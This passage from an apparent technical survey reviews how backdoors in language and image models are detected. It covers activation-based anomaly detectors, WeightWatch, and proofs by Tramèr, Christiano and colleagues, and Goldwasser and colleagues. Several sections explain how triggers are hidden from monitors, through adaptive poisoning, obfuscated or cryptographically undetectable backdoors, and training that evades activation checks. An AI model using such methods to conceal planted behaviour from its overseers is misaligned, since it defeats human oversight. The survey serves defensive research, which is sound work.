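The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its score was the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the vector for the new input, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the trusted vectors. It equals the ordinary distance from the average after whitening, the rescaling that SPECTRE also uses. Suppose two activations average zero, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

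Mallen and Belrose first trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, then used the probes' outputs as x in the formula, instead of the residual stream itself. With their best type of probe, the average AUROC was 0.94. It was at or very close to 1 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.78 on science questions.

These results may have been too easy to achieve, because the words "Alice" and "Bob" revealed which inputs were anomalous. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each name with a group of 16 and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted data. Detection got worse or stayed the same in nearly every task.

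They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance on residual-stream activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The next table covers four tasks on which both models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. It shows the average AUROC over all detectors and the best result from any single detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
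|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best results overstate what a defender could expect, because a defender without labelled anomalies could not know which detector and layer to choose. Even with the best choice, no detector worked well on the populations task for Llama. The same task was among the easier ones for Mistral, so a defender could not have predicted success on one model from success on the other.

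Access to a batch of unlabelled test inputs improved detection. A score adapted from SPECTRE, which looks for directions in which the new inputs vary more than the trusted ones, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This method suits a defender who reviews past prompts in batches, but it cannot stop the first attack.

More elaborate scores on the same activations added little. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from a nearest-neighbour method, and at 0.99 with those from counting sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. Detectors that estimated each attention head's influence on the answer behaved more differently, but combining them with activations brought no improvement.

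All these scores depended on how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt were. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance, and found no detector that worked well when this ratio was below 0.01. Qi and colleagues' latent separability assumption therefore matters here too, although nobody had tried to hide the effect of the name Bob on the activations. On the sentiment task, the models' behaviour depended strongly on the name, but their activations differed very little with it.

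Detection worked about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed (on Mistral, 0.828 and 0.790 for the Mahalanobis distance). ARC's framing requires this, since the detector has to detect when the same output is produced for a different reason. The result could also mean that the detectors were still responding to something about the names.

A contrast probe modelled on Anthropic's had an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral. This was not an exact replication, because the probe used pairs of common misconceptions and correct statements, and Bob follows bad rules without any intent to deceive. The low score still supports Anthropic's caution about how far the sleeper-agent result extends.

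In an earlier round of these experiments, EleutherAI also used the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images. The AUROC was around 0.8, depending on the layer, for a standard image classifier, and no better than chance for one trained to resist such images. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

### Finding the direction in the weights

Triggered prompts are rare in real traffic, which makes the direction that distinguishes them hard to find from activations alone. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show this in *Watch the Weights* with a model poisoned during its training on human feedback to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Principal component analysis separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. Contrast probes separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not fully separate triggered from untriggered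 ones.

Their method, WeightWatch, still reads activations but takes the directions from the model's weights. It is meant for a fine-tuned model whose original version is public. If W_base and W_post are a layer's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, then for the same incoming activations a, the layer's output changes by

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a

The top singular vectors of ΔW are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. Zhong and Raghunathan expect a planted behaviour to lie along some of them, so they take 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with activations from ordinary prompts. They flag a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside that range.

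The nine setups used to test WeightWatch covered light and full fine-tuning and poisoned human feedback. The triggers included fixed strings, combinations of several strings, and one modelled on the sleeper agents. After calibration on two large collections of chat conversations, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered uses, with a false positive rate below 1%. For screening prompts, these figures are more informative than an AUROC.

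The false positive rate also has a theoretical upper limit. If future prompts resemble past ones, then after n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can fall much faster, because one odd prompt often sets records along many directions at once.

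When WeightWatch flags a prompt, it also widens its limits to include that prompt. Its detection rate of 93% to 100% therefore applies to the first time a trigger appears, and a defender who ignores that alarm may not get another. The method works best on narrow behaviours. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic. Without the original model, using the singular vectors of the weights themselves gave perfect detection for some models and nearly random results for others.

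*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to use a second model. The defender fine-tunes it to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts where a mismatch remains. In tests on Qwen and Llama-2-7B models, the mismatch was larger for prompts with the trigger than for similar prompts without it in every backdoored model. For one backdoor, triggered by the words "Harry Potter", the researchers sorted prompts into 518 groups of ten and ranked the groups by mismatch. The trigger's group entered the top 5%, or about 26 groups, early in the backdoor's training, before the backdoor worked reliably. A person could read through that many groups, so the method is better suited to auditing a model than to blocking single prompts. The auditor's collection of prompts has to include something close to the trigger.

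In adversarial tests, including Yang and colleagues' tests on code, researchers have evaded detectors that read language models' activations. The activation-matching experiments were more encouraging because the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all when the attacker also trained it to keep the mismatch small. These experiments covered one kind of attacker, and a different kind might do better.

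Several detectors from 2026 don't use hidden activations. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to predict a large model's next words, and flags prompts for which the large model rejects many of the predictions. Most of its false alarms came from clean prompts with short answers, which have too few predictions to measure the rejection rate reliably. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides one prompt token at a time and reports AUROCs of at least 0.97 in one set of tests. It sets its threshold for a 5% false positive rate using 50 clean prompts, so each false positive adds two percentage points to the measured rate.

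*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running any prompts. The method had no false positives until the researchers tested it on six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and it flagged two of them. Rescaling the weight changes removed both errors. The original false positive rate had been measured only on models with the same training settings. WeightWatch's limits were similarly set using chat conversations, so a defender whose users mostly submit code or legal documents would have to measure its false positive rate again.

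## What can be proved about detecting attacked inputs

Every result so far comes from tests of particular detectors, so none rules out a better one. Two theorems limit what any detector can achieve, whichever activations it uses. The first shows that a reliable detector of adversarial examples would also yield a reliable classifier. The second shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can design the whole model can hide a backdoor from every efficient detector.

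### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a classifier and its detector as one function g, which returns either a label or "reject". At radius ε, g is robust on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and gives it the label y.
- It rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x.

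The robust error is the share of images for which g fails either condition. A detector that rejects everything fails the first condition. The second condition covers any change the attacker can make within the limit, including adaptive attacks as well as standard ones.

From g, Tramèr builds a classifier h that never rejects, and whose robust error at radius ε/2 is no higher than g's at radius ε. Given an input x′, h works as follows:

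1. If g accepts x′, h returns g's label.
2. If g rejects x′, h searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for any that g accepts, and returns that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, h returns a random label.

Suppose g is robust on x, and an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x′, its label is correct by the second condition. If g rejects x′, there is at least one accepted input for h to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different accepted input z instead, but by the triangle inequality

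d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so z is within ε of x, and g must have labelled it correctly. Therefore h can fail on an image only if g fails on it too.

For example, let x be the number 0 with label A, and let ε be 0.2. Suppose g accepts everything from −0.2 to 0.05 as A and rejects everything between 0.05 and 0.25. If an attacker moves the input to 0.08, g rejects it. The classifier h then searches from −0.02 to 0.18, where every accepted point has the label A, so h returns A. If g had accepted 0.15 as B, h might have returned the wrong label, but then g would not have been robust, since 0.15 is within 0.2 of x.

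The search makes h impractical. Trying just three settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking more than 10^1,465 images. Faster searches exist, but with a neural network none is guaranteed to find an accepted input. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector, but it does show that anyone with a robust detector can build a robust but very slow classifier from it without collecting more training data.

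Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at radius ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The proof needs a point halfway between the original and the attacked input, which always exists for L2 and L-infinity but not for every measure of distance. If computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject inputs therefore only doubles the radius at which robustness is possible.

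### What published detectors implicitly claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check the plausibility of 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + error on clean images)

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. He then compared each result with the best classifier he knew of at half the radius. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table shows some of these claims, including those for NIC and for the detectors by Lee and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel.

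| Detector | Data and limit | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
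| Roth | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The 96% figure for NIC on CIFAR-10 looks slightly too high. NIC's false positive rate there was at least 3.8%, so the bound gives 96% only if the detector missed no attacks and the classifier made no errors on clean images. With a clean error of 5%, the bound would give about 91%, still above the best classifier's 85%.

None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had not tried adaptive attacks and others had tried ones that were probably too weak. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues reported good results for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

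The theorem can't show that a particular claim is false, because the detector's designers may have found something new. But it gives a reason to doubt the claim before anyone has built an attack, and Carlini and Wagner, among others, have broken several of the 14 detectors.

Classifiers have improved since then, so some of the comparisons have changed. On CIFAR-10, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a model with 70.69% robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model from the same work fifth on a public leaderboard, so the best figure is somewhat higher. The claim by Lee and colleagues implies 81% at 10/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, so the listed model would reach at most 70.69% at 10/255, more than 10 percentage points below the implied figure.

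On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a model with 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% accuracy on clean images. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 must lie between these two numbers, so it may reach the 68% that NIC's claim implies. If it does, that claim no longer requires a better classifier than any known, though it could still be false. The claim by Hendrycks and Gimpel would still require one, because it implies 76% at 5/255 and no ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* exceeds 64% even at 4/255.

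Certified defences, which have a mathematical proof of their robust accuracy, fit the theorem closely. Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector with 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255. At twice these limits, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Limits of the reduction

This plausibility test assumes that unlimited computing time would not by itself make a classifier much more robust. Tramèr gives some evidence for this. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so their errors on new images seem to come from a lack of data rather than computation.

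*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks in which a question can have many valid answers. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the question can withstand attackers who would defeat any model fixed in advance. Extra computation at test time can therefore help on some tasks, but these tasks are artificial, and image classification may not behave the same way.

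The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes adversarial patches. If we measure a change by the area of the smallest patch that covers it, changing one pixel in the top left corner or one in the bottom right is a small change, but changing both requires a patch as large as the image. Many backdoor triggers are patches too, so we can infer little about them from the theorem.

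The theorem assumes an attacker who can find the worst input within the radius, so it doesn't rule out detectors that stop only weaker attackers, such as those who don't know about the detector.

### A game for detecting triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors without limiting how far a trigger may change an input. They did the work at ARC, which had earlier proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. They define a game over a class of functions F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, whose members return 0 or 1:

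1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which pair it is.

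The defender gets a complete description of the function, and so can compute every intermediate value. Guessing wins half the time.

A defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could pick an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function with one exceptional point and an unrelated random input, and could not do better than guess. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the defender has an advantage in the game that may not exist in practice.

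### Defence by learning

A defender with unlimited time can win by learning a replacement for the function they received. They label random inputs with the received function, learn a new function from these examples, and compare the two on the suspicious input. Because f and f* rarely differ, a moderate-sized sample probably contains no input where they do, and the new function will then usually agree with f at the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

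How well this works depends on the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is larger. With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, their proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and gives a winning probability of about 99.85%. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for large networks the guarantee exceeds one half only if ε is extremely small.

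The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but the same defence becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F accurately from labelled examples. The reverse is not true, because Christiano and colleagues also construct classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

Decision trees allow a faster defence that is closer to activation-based detection. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender only needs to flag inputs whose leaf is too deep.

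Suppose inputs are uniformly random bits, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. A leaf at depth k fixes k bits, so a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs reaches it. So at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ of inputs, or about one in a million, reach a leaf of f at depth 30 or more.

Let the trigger reach depth a in f and depth b in f*. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees gets different answers from them, and these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed 2⁻⁶⁰, so a + b must be at least 60. The trigger is random and almost never reaches depth 30 in f, so it almost always reaches a depth of more than 30 in f*. Flagging inputs whose paths in f* have at least 30 steps catches nearly every trigger and almost no ordinary inputs.

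Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also give an example that shows how such a defence can fail. Take the formula

f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

where writing two terms together means "and". It simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ or x₃x₄, and differs from f = x₃x₄ only for the input 1110. The same construction works with any number of bits. With 30 bits, the two formulas differ on one input in about a billion, yet every gate in f* receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that looked for unusual activity at single gates would find nothing wrong with the trigger. In the simplified formula, by contrast, the term x₁x₂x₃ and its longer equivalents are almost never on for random inputs, so rewriting a function before examining it might help.

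### Obfuscated backdoors

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for a richer class of functions, Boolean circuits of polynomial size, under two assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such an obfuscator rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that always give the same outputs.

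The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random. From this key, they can make a punctured key that computes every bit except the one for x*, which remains unpredictable to anyone who has only the punctured key. The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

- The original f uses the full key.
- An intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and stores the correct bit for x*.
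- The backdoored f* uses the punctured key and stores the wrong bit for x*.

The first two circuits always give the same outputs, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The last two differ only in the stored bit, and telling which bit is correct would require predicting the pseudorandom function without its full key. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f from f* noticeably better than by guessing. Recording every gate's activity doesn't help, because the defender already has the whole circuit. With unlimited time, the defender could tell them apart, since f* differs from f on exactly one input.

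This attacker can design the function however they like. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, although trained networks may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who knew the full key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how a model was built might make detection possible. The theorem covers a whole class of circuits and does not settle whether efficient defences exist for narrower classes, such as circuits with few layers.

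### Inspecting a model without an input

In the game, the defender receives a suspicious input because finding a backdoor from the model alone can be impossible, even in simpler settings. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed this with two kinds of construction, in which a malicious training service plants the backdoor.

The first construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and a valid signature changes the classifier's answer. Only the attacker has the secret key for signing. If one-way functions exist, nobody else can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by reading the weights. But the construction does not hide the check. A defender who located it in the network could wait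 for a triggered input and see the check succeed, so inspecting inputs is easier here than searching for triggers.

The second kind hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and manipulates only the random numbers it uses. Under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient test, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. This also undermines attempts to certify robustness, because a model in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from one with no adversarial examples.

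*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these white-box constructions cover only single-layer networks and that nobody had tested them on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks that take whole-number inputs, provided the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and later layers roughly preserve distances. The attacker gets a secret vector z that can be added to any input with almost no change in the network's output.

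This reverses the usual adversarial example, since the input changes a lot and the output hardly changes. It is also particularly hard to detect from activations, because x and x + z produce nearly the same activations in the first layer and therefore must do so in every later layer. A detector that reads these activations has almost nothing to distinguish the two inputs, although a check on the raw input might tell them apart.

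Some defences don't require detecting attacked inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can respond with a larger trigger. A customer could require proof that the service trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Further training is less reliable, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

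### Attackers who only supply data

These cryptographic attackers control the model or its training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot achieve the same secrecy. If training on some number of labelled examples installs a trigger rule that works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned that rule. A defender with as many representative labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

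Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. The easy rule depended on one number in a secret position, and the hard rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 with secret weights. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers along with ordinary lists, and the defender had the same amount of labelled data. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other lists.

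| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models learned many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so the backdoor didn't work for the attacker either.

The result is consistent with the adaptive poisoning of Qi and colleagues, which closed most of the gap between clean and poisoned activations. An attacker can hide poison from a clustering method and still leave a rule that someone with labelled triggers could learn. But a defender who screens inputs usually has no labelled triggers. Kaneko tried generating them by searching the backdoored model for likely trigger strings. This worked well when the trigger was one string or two that had to appear together. When it was ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately,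 even with 10,000 examples.
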